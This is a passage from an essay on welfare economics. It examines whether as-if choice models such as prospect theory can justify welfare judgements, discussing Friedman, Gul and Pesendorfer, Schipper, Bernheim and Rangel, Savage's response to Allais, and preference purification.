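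Moscati's main example of a behavioural model is cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992. In this theory, people value gains and losses from a reference point and distort probabilities. They might treat a 50 per cent chance as if it were 25 per cent, for example. To follow the theory literally, a person would have to put a number on every outcome, calculate a weight for each from differences between distorted probabilities, multiply each number by its weight and add the results. Moscati remarks that experts find these calculations difficult. Another version of the theory avoids the arithmetic by starting from preferences, but it requires them to be complete, transitive and stable, and people's preferences are often none of these. For example, people seem to be more averse to risk when they insure their homes than when they insure their cars.

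The priority heuristic is a rule of thumb with much easier steps. It applies to choices between two gambles:

1. Compare the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the best prize on offer, take the gamble with the better worst outcome.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least ten percentage points, take the gamble where the worst outcome is less likely.
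3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the higher best prize, or the better chance of it if the prizes are equal.

In Allais's first choice, the worst outcomes are $2,400 and nothing, so the rule selects the certain $2,400. In the second, both gambles can pay nothing, with probabilities of 66 and 67 per cent. These probabilities are too close for the rule to choose by them, so it selects the gamble with the $2,500 prize. It therefore predicts the common pair of choices, which no utility function can fit.

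Moscati doubts that people follow this rule either. Its inventors restrict it to cases where neither gamble's average payoff is at least twice the other's, so people would have to work out the averages before using a rule meant to spare them that work. Experiments also suggest that people consider the outcomes between the best and the worst, which the rule leaves out.

One could reply that people do the calculations unconsciously. Moscati considers this a roundabout way of admitting that the calculations are as-if, because only people's choices could support the claim. But an unconscious process might leave other evidence, such as how long people take to decide or the order in which they look at the numbers. Defenders of a model would have to produce such evidence, and showing that the model fits people's choices more closely would not be enough.

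Moscati defends as-if modelling and thinks that a fictional mechanism can help to explain choices as well as predict them. He explicitly leaves aside what this means for the normative use of the models, so his argument doesn't justify drawing welfare conclusions from them. It also removes one possible reason for drawing such conclusions. An economist can't argue that the values in prospect theory are psychologically real and therefore measure welfare, unless there is evidence that they are real beyond the model's success in predicting choices. The priority heuristic has no utility function, so although it can predict which gamble Cora will take, it contains no number that could represent how good the gamble is for her.

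### Forecasting effects and ranking them

To choose between policies, a government needs to forecast the effects of each and rank them. Friedman separated these tasks in his 1953 essay, writing that every policy conclusion rests on a prediction, but that two people can agree about all the consequences of a law and disagree about whether they are desirable. He thought that most disputes about economic policy in the West came from different forecasts. His example was the minimum wage. He saw people agreeing that everyone should have a living wage, but disagreeing about whether the law would reduce poverty or increase it by putting people out of work.

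Suppose 100 people earn slightly less than the poverty line, and a reliable model predicts that a minimum wage would lift 92 of them above it and put the other eight out of work. A government that wants as few poor people as possible should pass the law. One that gives priority to the very poorest may have to reject it, because the eight would be poorer than anyone is now. An economist can advise either government without knowing whether employers calculate their profits the way the model assumes. The example also suggests that the consensus Friedman saw may hide disagreement about goals, since both governments could say they are against poverty.

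An instrumentalist can use a psychologically inaccurate model to give advice when the goal is longer life. Suppose an economist models smokers as weighing the pleasure of each cigarette against its price and the harm to their health. The economist uses the model to forecast that a tax would reduce smoking by a fifth, and doctors estimate how many years of life this would save. If the forecast is right, the fact that real smokers do no such weighing doesn't affect the advice.

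Suppose the economist also uses the model's utility function to rank the outcomes. The tax then makes every smoker worse off, ignoring how the government uses the revenue, because in the model they were already smoking the amount that was best for them. This conclusion depends on the claim that smokers weighed the harm correctly, which the forecast did not require. Friedman and Savage declined to make that kind of claim when they wrote that people choose as if they knew the odds.

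The billiard example can hide this difference. The rules of billiards determine what counts as a good shot, so someone who can predict an expert's shots can also judge them. A firm's accounts provide a similar standard for profit. But economists infer Cora's utilities from her choices, so we can't learn anything from a high score about how well her life is going unless we use "welfare" simply as a name for what people choose, as the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer do.

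Predictions of people's choices can support a norm when there is separate evidence that those people are successful. Jallais, Pradier and Teira, in *Facts, Norms and Expected Utility Functions*, find this argument in the work of Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed an early version of expected utility theory in 1738. Bernoulli claimed that his rule described what prudent merchants and insurers already did, and that others would do well to follow it. The Marquis de Condorcet later objected that sensible merchants first want to be nearly certain of keeping what their families need to live on. He disputed the accuracy of Bernoulli's description but agreed that we should learn from people whose ventures had succeeded. For both of them, the argument also needed the premise that imitating such people is a good way to achieve our own goals.

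Friedman himself warned that a theory that succeeds for one purpose may fail for another. His example was a theory that correctly predicts when firms will adopt a common system for pricing deliveries but may not predict whether there is enough evidence of a conspiracy to take them to court. He added that success in one task should still give us somewhat more confidence about a related one. Perhaps, then, a utility function that predicts choices well deserves some confidence as a measure of welfare. But while lawyers can check the theory about conspiracies against letters and memorandums, an economist checking the utility function would need some other indicator of how well people's lives go, such as their health or their own reports, and a reason to trust that indicator.

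Without such a check, a feature that improves the predictions can distort the ranking. Cora's utility rises steeply above $10,000 because the model has to account for her lottery ticket. Suppose that her neighbour Dan has the same wealth and utilities, that their utilities can be compared, and that utility rises evenly between $10,000 and $15,000. If the government takes $600 from Dan and gives it to Cora, his utility falls by 0.05 and hers rises by about 0.07. Total utility goes up, so the model appears to favour a transfer between two equally rich people. *Welfare vs. Utility* helps explain the problem by treating utility as a hybrid of welfare and people's attitude to risks to their welfare. If Cora simply enjoys taking risks, the steep part of her curve is no evidence that another $600 would do her more good than it does Dan.

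The economist Manski warns that economists sometimes choose a measure of social welfare because it justifies policies they already favour. An adviser who recommends a cigarette tax because it would save lives has at least stated a goal that smokers can dispute if they care more about pleasure than about a long life. If the adviser opposes the tax because it lowers smokers' utility, smokers may not notice the value judgement, since the utility estimate comes from the same model that predicts their choices.

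## The view that welfare analysis needs choices and nothing else

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, economic theorists at Princeton, think an economist can say that a cigarette tax lowers smokers' utility without claiming anything about what smokers want or feel. *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) defines welfare by choice, so smokers are better off without the tax if and only if they would choose to be without it. If this is right, a false psychology cannot undermine an economist's conclusions about welfare, because the economist has not assumed any psychology.

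### Welfare as a summary of choices

Gul and Pesendorfer write that in standard economics "welfare is defined to be synonymous with choice behavior", a line that Schipper (2009) quotes and disputes in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?* On this definition, saying that the lottery makes Cora better off means only that she would buy the ticket if she could. The claim is false if she would turn the ticket down, but it doesn't matter whether she enjoys the week of waiting or has the odds wrong. So a model that predicts the wrong choices leads to wrong conclusions about welfare, but one that predicts the right choices does not, even if it misdescribes the reasons for them.

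One of their reasons is that economic data consist of choices. In passages quoted in a critical blog post, Noahpinion's *"The Case for Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), they point out that a physical examination can't reveal how averse to risk someone is. They also argue that a new theory inspired by psychology adds nothing if it predicts the same choices as existing theory, and that economists can test it on choices if it predicts different ones.

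Gul and Pesendorfer also think that economics and psychology ask different questions. They find it absurd to refute a theory of choice with evidence about the brain. If drug addicts bought so consistently that a utility function fitted all their purchases, they argue, it would be equally absurd to conclude that the limbic system, a part of the brain involved in emotion, doesn't exist. A post on Econlib (2006) accepts this for brain scans but not for psychology in general, because psychologists test the assumptions economists make about how likely people think various events are.

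Gul and Pesendorfer's remaining reason concerns the economist's role. Standard welfare economics takes people's preferences as given and uses them to evaluate institutions. An economist who judged people's lives by their happiness might have to recommend that they change their preferences, or that someone in authority intervene on their behalf. Gul and Pesendorfer call this "a form of social activism". They think the economist should defer to the chooser, not act as a therapist. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List 2016) describes what remains as a very thin kind of welfare economics. It assesses whether an outcome is efficient relative to the preferences that people's choices reveal, much as Edgeworth's contract curve did.

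The argument from data is weak even if we accept the definition. Under that definition, a statement about welfare is a prediction about what people would choose, and evidence other than choices can improve such predictions. In *The case for mindful economics*, the behavioural economist Camerer gives the example of a new product, which has no record of past choices. He also describes a study of people's dislike of bets with unknown odds. He and his colleagues used people's choices to estimate a parameter for the strength of this dislike, and found that it correlated with activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes. They extrapolated to zero activity and predicted that patients with damage to this region would choose as if their parameter were 0.85. The patients' choices later gave an estimate of 0.82.

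Gul and Pesendorfer could accept this result and still insist that choices are the final test. Their deference to the chooser is harder to assess, because economists can have different grounds for it. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) suggests three: choices may be good proxies for well-being, a general policy of deference may lead to better government, or choice may matter in itself. Someone who treats choices as a proxy needs to know how good a proxy they are, which depends on whether people understand their options and aim at their own good. Someone who expects better government needs evidence that officials would do worse than people choosing for themselves. Only those who think choice matters in itself can ignore psychology, and they are relying on a value judgement. Noahpinion similarly complains that using choice as the standard of welfare is as much a matter of opinion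 as using happiness.

### Egoists by definition

Sen's objection to revealed preference, that it makes egoism true by definition, also applies to this view. If people's utility is just a number that represents their choices, then anyone who chooses consistently maximises their own utility, whether they are a miser or give everything away.

Iris, a nurse, might volunteer for a posting in an epidemic because she thinks she ought to, even though she expects to be exhausted and may well fall ill. In Sen's terms, she would be acting from commitment. If welfare is synonymous with choice, the posting makes her better off, and a government that cancelled it would harm her.

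Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that they attribute no motive to Iris, selfish or otherwise. Hausman (2012), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, finds two readings of preference in Sen. A preference ranking can order options by how much a person expects to benefit from them, or it can merely represent the person's choices. Egoism is a substantive claim only on the first reading, so an economist who keeps to the second asserts nothing false about Iris.

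But on this definition, the fact that a policy improves welfare no longer gives the usual reason for adopting it. A government may have an excellent reason to let Iris go, because the decision is hers, but respecting her decision doesn't imply that the posting is good for her. This matters if the government considers paying nurses for the hardship. Iris would go without any payment, so by the definition she has already gained and there is no hardship to make up for. Most people would think she has made a sacrifice, and that this makes the case for paying her strong.

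### A machine with welfare

Schipper tests the definition with a black box. We observe only that whatever is inside selected x when it could have had y. By the definition, it has maximised its welfare. We then learn that it is a machine. Schipper thinks most economists would find it absurd to say that a machine has welfare, but the fact that it is a machine is not a choice. An economist who admits only choices as evidence therefore has no reason to withdraw the conclusion that the machine maximised its welfare.

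Perhaps a test could expose the machine through its choices. In Schipper's story, Bob wants to marry Ann but first wants to make sure that she is human, and he accepts only her choices as evidence. He offers her an option that pays $100 if no odd number is the sum of two even numbers. If she doesn't take it, she gets a default that pays nothing if no such number exists. An educated person sees that none exists and takes the $100. A machine that checks the odd numbers one after another will search forever and end up with the default.

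But a machine that always accepts would also get the money. Bob could detect this machine by swapping the payoffs, although another could pass both tests. For any finite set of menus, an engineer could build a machine that looks up its answers in a table of a person's choices. No test based on choices from those menus would distinguish the machine from the person.

Schipper also proves that no procedure can determine, for every machine, whether its choices satisfy a given list of consistent axioms. The proof uses a machine that runs some other program and, if that program finishes, chooses as the axioms require. Determining whether this machine satisfies the axioms would require determining whether the program finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program. Schipper's theorem seems less important for welfare economics than the lookup table, because economists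 study particular people and don't need a procedure that covers every possible machine.

Economists could reply to Schipper by stipulating that they are studying people, but he answers that this already brings in evidence other than choices. A defender could grant this and adopt a narrower rule that uses other evidence to determine whose welfare counts, and choices alone to determine how well those individuals are doing. The black box doesn't refute that rule, but it raises doubts about the reason for deferring to choice. If selecting x mattered in itself, it should matter when the machine does it. If it matters only when someone's life can go better or worse, we seem to be interested in choices because of their connection to that person's life.

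### Whether preferences are more than patterns of choice

Dietrich and List argue against the theory of preference underlying the definition. They call it behaviourism, the view that preferences and beliefs are only ways of redescribing behaviour. They defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real states of mind that we can't observe directly, just as physicists can't directly observe electrons.

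They argue that no science has a fixed set of admissible evidence. Better microscopes let scientists observe things their predecessors could only speculate about, and economists may likewise come to use verbal reports or physiological measurements. Even if choices were the only evidence, economists' theories could still be about something else. Archaeologists find pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Two theories of an ancient society could fit every pot ever found and still disagree about the society, in which case at least one theory would be wrong.

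Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economics should not turn into brain science. But they think it is a mistake to infer that economics can do without the mind, because explaining an action by beliefs and desires is different from explaining it by neurons.

Dietrich and List discuss economics as a science of behaviour and deliberately set welfare aside, but their argument has a consequence for it. If preferences are real states of mind, an economist can predict Cora's purchases perfectly and still be mistaken about what she wants. Anyone who identifies welfare with the satisfaction of preferences then has to worry about whether a model's psychology is false. Gul and Pesendorfer could avoid this worry by conceding that minds are real and continuing to define welfare by choice. They would then have to defend the definition on moral grounds, because they could no longer argue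 that the word "welfare" has nothing else to refer to.

### Hidden judgements about what is good for people

The economist Martin Kolmar argues that such a definition cannot be neutral even if we accept it. In *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics* (2026), a working paper from the research network CESifo, he disputes the claim that economists can infer welfare from behaviour without assuming anything about what people ought to value. He finds five points at which behaviour leaves the inference open, including how to divide the world into options, which things people's preferences range over, what rule leads from preferences to choices, and how satisfying a preference translates into experience. People often have no experience of a new option, which makes the problem worse.

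A polite guest who declines the last apple in a bowl, but would take it if there were also an orange, illustrates the problem of deciding what counts as the same option. If "an apple" is the same option in both cases, the guest is inconsistent. If "the last apple" is a different option from "an apple with an orange left over", the guest is consistent, and politeness counts towards the guest's welfare. The guest's choices are the same under both descriptions, so the economist has to decide which differences matter before ranking the options.

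Kolmar concludes that no version of the theory is both definite enough to rank outcomes and neutral about what people should care about. Economists present the theory as subjectivist, meaning that a person's own attitudes determine what is good for them, but he argues that every usable version contains objectivist commitments, which are claims about what is good for people regardless of their attitudes.

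Kolmar seems right that choices don't come with descriptions, but decisions about how to describe them may not all be objectivist. An economist could ask the guest whether being polite matters to them, and use the answer to define the options. This would respect the guest's own attitude, but the answer would also be evidence about the guest's mind. A defender of Gul and Pesendorfer can therefore avoid Kolmar's charge of objectivism here, but only by giving up the claim that welfare analysis needs only choices.

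### People whose choices depend on the frame

The definition also assumes that there is a single answer to what a person would choose, and there may not be. At the companies that changed their savings plans, far more new employees saved when enrolment was automatic than when they had to sign up. Unless the people hired before and after the change were very different, many would have saved under one arrangement but not the other.

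Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, extend choice-based welfare economics to people who have no utility function, such as someone who follows the priority heuristic. They hold that choices can guide us "because they are choices", not because they reflect some underlying aim. Their method therefore makes no assumption about how people decide.

They describe a choice situation by two things: the menu X of available options, and a frame d, which they call an ancillary condition. A frame is a feature of the situation, such as a default or the order of a list, that may affect the choice but that a planner does not count as part of the options. C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose from X in frame d, and G is the set of situations that the analyst accepts as a guide to welfare. Option x is then better than option y, written x ≻ y, under this condition:

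x ≻ y if and only if y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in G whose menu X contains both x and y

In words, x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating frames from options by asking what would change if a planner made the decision on the person's behalf. A red car is red whoever picks it, so the colour belongs to the option. The time at which the person chooses belongs to the frame, because it is a feature of the person's own decision and the planner's decision is a different act. They don't put every feature into the options, because each option would then appear in only one situation and we could learn nothing from comparing situations. They accept that analysts may classify features differently, and Kolmar worries about this kind of freedom.

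Suppose Lena has started a new job. She may be able to save in a cheap plan or in an expensive one that differs only in its fees, or she may not save at all.

| Menu | Enrolment is the default | Lena has to sign up |
|---|---|---|
| cheap plan, no saving | cheap plan | no saving |
| expensive plan, no saving | expensive plan | no saving |
| cheap plan, expensive plan | cheap plan | cheap plan |
| all three | cheap plan | no saving |

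Lena never takes the expensive plan when the cheap one is available, so by this criterion the cheap plan is better for her, and an employer who lowers the fees of savers like her improves their welfare. But she chooses the cheap plan over not saving when enrolment is the default, and chooses not to save when it isn't. Neither option is better than the other by this criterion, so an employer can't use the criterion to determine whether automatic enrolment would help her.

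The criterion can at least never rank options in a circle. If a ≻ b, b ≻ c and c ≻ a, a person offered all three could not choose b because a is available, c because b is available, or a because c is available. But they have to choose something, so the three rankings cannot all hold. The traveller with circular preferences picks Cardiff over Bangkok, Bangkok over Amsterdam and Amsterdam over Cardiff. If the traveller picks Cardiff when offered all three cities, then Cardiff is better than Bangkok and Bangkok is better than Amsterdam, but Cardiff and Amsterdam remain unranked, because the traveller has chosen each of them when the other was available.

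Bernheim and Rangel also prove that their criterion never overrules a choice in G, and that it ranks at least as many pairs as any other criterion with this property. So no other such criterion would give Lena's employer an answer. But because the criterion never overrules a choice, one unusual choice is enough to remove a ranking. If Lena took the expensive plan once, because it came first on a badly printed form, the criterion would no longer rank the cheap plan above it. Bernheim and Rangel grant that if we included every conceivable frame, people's choices might be so inconsistent that they would be almost useless as a guide.

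### Throwing out a frame

They therefore allow the analyst to leave situations out of G. Suppose an economist thinks that people who have to sign up often fail to save because they put off the paperwork, and so discards the right-hand column of Lena's table. In the remaining situations, Lena never chooses no saving when a plan is available. The cheap plan now counts as better than no saving, and automatic enrolment counts as making her better off. But the expensive plan now also counts as better than no saving, although Lena may have stayed in it only because she never looked at the fees.

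Another economist may think automatic enrolment is the frame that leads to error, because people stay in a plan out of inertia. This economist discards the left-hand column and concludes that not saving is better than either plan. The two economists agree about everything Lena does but give her employer opposite advice.

Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar disagreement about choices made at different times. A person may choose one thing a day in advance and another when the moment comes. Some would trust the earlier choice because temptation is absent, while others would trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. They write that choice patterns alone "cannot resolve that controversy", and they ask analysts to state such judgements openly and, where possible, to justify them by objective criteria.

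For Lena, the relevant evidence would be whether she knew about the form, understood the fees and noticed the deductions from her pay. This is much less than a complete theory of how she decides, but it still concerns her psychology, and an economist can get it wrong. Suppose the economist who blames paperwork is mistaken. Lena chose not to sign up because she was using the money to pay off an expensive loan, and once enrolled, she assumed that the deductions were a tax. The economist has then discarded her considered choice and kept the one she made in ignorance. The resulting criterion gives a definite but wrong answer because the economist had a false belief about Lena's mind.

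### Bernheim's later defence

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim keeps the criterion but gives it a different foundation, and says that he no longer agrees with all of his earlier positions. He now argues for deferring to people's judgement of their own lives, partly because the lives are theirs and partly because nobody else has direct access to their experience. But in his approach the analyst first decides which choices merit deference, and applies the criterion only to those.

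To decide which choices merit deference, Bernheim distinguishes direct judgements, about outcomes that people care about for their own sake, from indirect judgements, about the means to those outcomes. In his example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She likes bananas best, then apples, then pears, and she takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as containing bananas. Her indirect judgement about the boxes is faulty, but her direct judgement about the fruit is not. He thinks that behavioural economics has discredited many indirect judgements and no direct ones. On his view, a choice does not merit deference when it rests on a misunderstanding of which options lead to which outcomes.

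This avoids the circular reasoning he finds in other work, where economists identify mistakes as choices that conflict with true preferences, and true preferences as what people choose when they make no mistakes. If Lena failed to sign up because she wrongly believed her employer would contribute nothing, we can discard that choice without knowing whether she ought to save. Other evidence, such as what people say about their well-being, can also help us estimate what they would choose if properly informed.

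If Lena understood everything in both frames, both of her choices merit deference, and they still conflict. Bernheim would accept that conflict. When the lowest price a person would accept for an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on the frame, he concludes that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to them. Suppose Lena would pay up to $500 a year to stay in the cheap plan when enrolment is the default, but would need a payment of $100 a year to join when it isn't. The plan is then worth between −$100 and $500 a year to her. The criterion still doesn't rank the plan against no saving, but it does rank the plan with a $150 annual bonus above no saving, because she would take it in either frame.

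A range like this can arise without any ignorance on our part. Bernheim doubts that people carry a complete set of true preferences. He thinks they probably weigh up the many aspects of their experience only when they have to, for instance to make a choice or answer a question, and may do so differently each time. If so, the preferences people would have had without errors of reasoning, which preference purification is meant to reconstruct, may not exist. But the same range would appear if Lena had a settled view about saving and one of the frames distorted it in a way we hadn't discovered. The criterion treats both cases alike, even though only the second has an answer for us to find.

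Bernheim considers the objection that all the judgements we observe are indirect and distorted by faulty reasoning, so we could never learn people's direct judgements. He replies that most behavioural economists don't believe human decisions are defective everywhere, and that research mostly points to problems within limited domains. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it is a claim about psychology, and his framework depends on it.

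The test for mistakes doesn't help with Iris either. It wouldn't disqualify her choice, because she knows what the posting will be like and has no false beliefs about where it will lead. Bernheim lists "when we choose, we seek to benefit ourselves" among the premises of standard welfare economics. Iris wasn't seeking to benefit herself, and we would have to ask her why she went to the posting to learn that.

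## The view that utility theory is a standard and departures from it are mistakes

Bernheim sets a choice aside when the chooser misunderstood where the options would lead. Many behavioural economists go further and think a person has made a mistake if their choices conflict with one another or with expected utility theory. They think an adviser should work out what the person would have chosen without the mistake. On this view, expected utility theory can be the right standard for people's choices even if it doesn't describe them accurately. Evidence that people violate the theory is therefore no reason to give it up as a standard, since an adviser would have nothing to correct if everyone met it.

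### Savage's second thoughts

Savage presented his axioms for expected utility theory at a conference in Paris in May 1952. Over lunch, Allais asked him to make two choices between gambles, and his answers broke one of the axioms, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, recount. The prizes were much larger than in the version of the puzzle described earlier:

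- Situation 1: Gamble 1 pays $500,000 for certain. Gamble 2 pays $2,500,000 with a 10 per cent chance, $500,000 with an 89 per cent chance and nothing with a 1 per cent chance.
- Situation 2: Gamble 3 pays $500,000 with an 11 per cent chance and otherwise nothing. Gamble 4 pays $2,500,000 with a 10 per cent chance and otherwise nothing.

Like many people, Savage preferred Gamble 1 in the first situation and Gamble 4 in the second. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), he explains how he changed his mind. He imagined that a draw from 100 numbered tickets decided the prizes.

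| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

If the draw produces one of tickets 12 to 100, the choice makes no difference in either situation. On the other eleven tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Both choices therefore depend on whether Savage would give up a gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He found that he would rather keep the gift, and concluded that he should prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. He still felt the attraction of his earlier preference for Gamble 4, but concluded that in reversing it he had "corrected an error".

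Savage compared himself to a man who is buying a car for $2,134.56 and is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85 because the difference seems trifling. He then realizes that he would never spend $93.85 on a radio if he already had the car.

Savage thought that common violations of his axioms don't refute them, much as common mistakes in addition don't refute arithmetic. But if someone deliberates thoroughly and still holds two preferences that conflict with the theory, he said, that person must abandon or modify it. Bernoulli had given up the rule of maximising average winnings in this way. The evidence that bears on the norm is therefore what people accept after reflection, not their first answers. Dietrich and colleagues find much the same test in the work of the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa, who proposes to "preach" the classical theory and to call it a successful norm if people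 then wish to change their choices.

People who reflect on their choices, as Savage did, need not reach his conclusion. When he replaced the stated chances with numbered tickets, he assumed that only the probabilities of the prizes matter. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) calls this the reduction principle and suggests that the dispute between Savage and Allais could depend on whether one accepts it. In the original version, someone who picks Gamble 4 and wins nothing may never learn whether Gamble 3 would have paid. With the tickets, the same person may discover that they held ticket 1 and would have won $500,000 with Gamble 3. Someone who would mind discovering this can reasonably deny that the two versions pose the same choice.

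Even if we accept Savage's reasoning, it is a poor model for correcting other people. Dietrich and colleagues point out that Savage changed his own preference using his own judgment, whereas an economist who wants to correct a stranger has to know which preference to change. The traveller with circular preferences must give up at least one of them to be consistent, but we can't tell which from the circularity alone.

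### Correcting a patient's answers

Doctors sometimes have to decide for patients who can't reconsider what they've said. For these cases, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, propose using prospect theory to describe what the patient said and expected utility theory to decide what to do.

Suppose Ruth is unconscious, but in an earlier survey she judged life with her illness to be as good as a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of full health and a 10 per cent chance of death. If death has a utility of 0 and full health a utility of 1, expected utility theory implies that life with the illness has a utility of 0.90 for her. But Ruth may have given the chance of death more weight than its 10 per cent probability, in which case her answer reflects her attitude to the gamble as well as her view of the illness.

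Prospect theory separates the two by replacing each probability p with a decision weight w(p), for which Tversky and Kahneman proposed this function:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

They estimated γ at 0.61 for gains. For Ruth's 90 per cent, the top of the fraction is about 0.94 and the bottom about 1.32, so the weight is about 0.71. If we leave out loss aversion (the extra weight people give to losses), the gamble was worth 0.71 to Ruth, and so was life with her illness. The doctor keeps this utility, discards the weighting function and uses the true probabilities from then on. The value of curing Ruth rises from 0.10 to 0.29.

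A difference of this size could change how a health service spends its money. If the service adds up patients' utilities using the uncorrected figure, it will count ten cures like Ruth's as equal to saving one person for a life in full health. If it uses the corrected figure, it will need only about three and a half such cures to equal saving that person.

It could also change Ruth's own treatment. Suppose a surgeon can offer an operation that has an 80 per cent chance of restoring her to full health and will otherwise kill her. Its expected utility is 0.80, which is below the original figure of 0.90 but above the corrected figure of 0.71, so the correction favours operating. Yet Ruth said that she would need a 90 per cent chance to accept such a gamble. If she could wake up and answer, she would refuse. The doctor would be operating against her stated preference because, by the standard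 of expected utility theory, she gave the chance of dying too much weight.

Bleichrodt and colleagues prefer to interview patients and ask them to reconsider conflicting answers, and they recommend the correction only when this is impossible. Their evidence for the correction involves two ways of measuring utilities. Researchers can fix a guaranteed outcome and adjust the odds of a gamble until the two are equally good, as in Ruth's survey, or fix the gamble and adjust the guaranteed outcome. If people followed expected utility theory, both methods would yield the same utilities. In practice the results differ systematically, and in an experiment the correction removed the discrepancy.

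That is good evidence that prospect theory describes how the answers differ, but weaker evidence that we should act on the corrected figures. Two methods can agree about Ruth's utilities once we remove her attitude to risk, and she might still defend that attitude.

### A rational agent in a psychological shell

Bleichrodt and colleagues attribute inconsistent answers to imperfect instruments, which fail to "tap perfectly into the clients' values". This assumes that the values themselves are consistent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, think that most behavioural economists who write about welfare make the same assumption. These economists try to remove the errors from people's preferences, which Hausman calls preference purification. According to Infante and colleagues, they treat each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped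 inside a psychological shell. The shell includes inattention, poor memory and weak will, which psychologists can study. The economists simply assume that the agent inside exists and has preferences that are complete, consistent and independent of the frame.

Some mistakes are easy to identify without any such assumption. If two companies supply the same electricity and a household picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, it would clearly rather pay less. Infante and colleagues accept that options like these can be ranked objectively by price. They contrast such cases with an experiment on coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Others, who received the mug first and could then sell it back, valued it at $7.12. Both groups could go home with the same things, so it seems irrational for the valuation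 to double. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Infante and colleagues' main argument starts from a cafeteria example that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler made famous in their work on nudges, policies that steer people's choices by changing how the options appear. Joe, a customer, takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. Sunstein and Thaler want to know what he would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues therefore imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of these but is otherwise exactly like Joe, and ask whether he would also tend to take whatever was at the front.

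SuperReasoner knows exactly how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, but there may still be no fact about how much enjoyment is worth how much health to him. If reasoning doesn't settle the comparison, he breaks no rule by following his inclination, which, like Joe's, favours whatever is at the front of the counter. His choices would then depend on the frame even though he makes no errors. An LSE blog post similarly argues that desires for health and tastiness are vague, and that our surroundings may lead us to trade them off in different but equally permissible ways on different occasions.

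If a rational person must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner could make one up, arbitrarily if necessary. But Joe would not have held that ranking all along, and the cafeteria's manager would have no way of discovering it.

Infante and colleagues make the same objection to the correction for probability weighting. With the weighting function used for Ruth, raising the chance of a prize from 99 per cent to certainty adds about 0.088 to the decision weight, while raising it from 10 to 11 per cent adds about 0.009. This difference can explain why people take the certain $500,000 in Allais's first situation and the larger prize in the second. Bleichrodt and colleagues' method treats the difference as an error to remove. It would be an error if people tried to calculate expected utilities and mistook the decision weights for probabilities, but nobody thinks they do this. They have just read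 the odds and would state them correctly if asked.

An economist who defends prospect theory as an as-if model therefore has little basis for saying that Ruth misjudged her chance of dying. The model fits her answer by weighting 90 per cent as if it were 71 per cent, but it isn't meant to describe what she believed. Perhaps she did misjudge the risk because percentages confused her, which we could have checked by asking her to imagine ten patients, one of whom dies. But if she understood the risk and was frightened of it, it's hard to see what mistake the doctor would be correcting.

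Infante and colleagues would accept the method if it were described more modestly. An economist's model of unemployment might require one home address for each job seeker, though some people have two and others have none. The economist assigns addresses somewhat arbitrarily to make the data fit, without claiming to have discovered where people really live. A doctor who needs one consistent set of utilities could "regularise" Ruth's answers in the same way. Bleichrodt and colleagues come close to this description when they call their assumptions controversial, but the best they can think of when doctors must decide on "quick and dirty data". Under this description, the doctor would have a workable rule but could no longer tell Ruth's family that she would have wanted the operation had she thought more clearly.

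### Hausman's reply and the two Joes

Hausman denied that purification needs an inner agent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) set out his example and answer it in *'On the Econ within'*. In Hausman's version, Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks we can infer that health and appearance matter more to Joe than the pleasure of sweets, and that he would choose fruit if he weren't making a mistake. The inference uses ordinary facts about Joe's psychology, and Joe can confirm or dispute it.

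In Infante and colleagues' version, Joe also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can be too rigid about their resolutions. In the cafeteria, hungry and facing the cake, he weighs all this and chooses the cake. Later, in front of the mirror, he notices his waistline and regrets his choice. But if he had come to the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might equally have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking him which situation brings out his true self won't help, because his answer may depend on where he is when we ask.

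Hausman had also suggested experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues reply that we often can't tell which presentation is unbiased. For example, researchers can ask people to choose between two options or to put a price on each. Neither method seems biased, yet for some pairs people choose one option and put a higher price on the other.

If Joe's regrets run in both directions, they can't show which choice was the mistake.

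But Hausman's Joe may also exist. If someone regrets every cake, even while still sitting in the cafeteria, and never regrets the fruit, we have fairly good evidence of what they would rather do. Infante and colleagues argue that there is "no general reason" to expect preferences that stay the same in every frame, but some people could still have them. An adviser would have to establish this for each person, which is hard to do when setting a policy for a whole cafeteria.

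### Consistency without an inner agent

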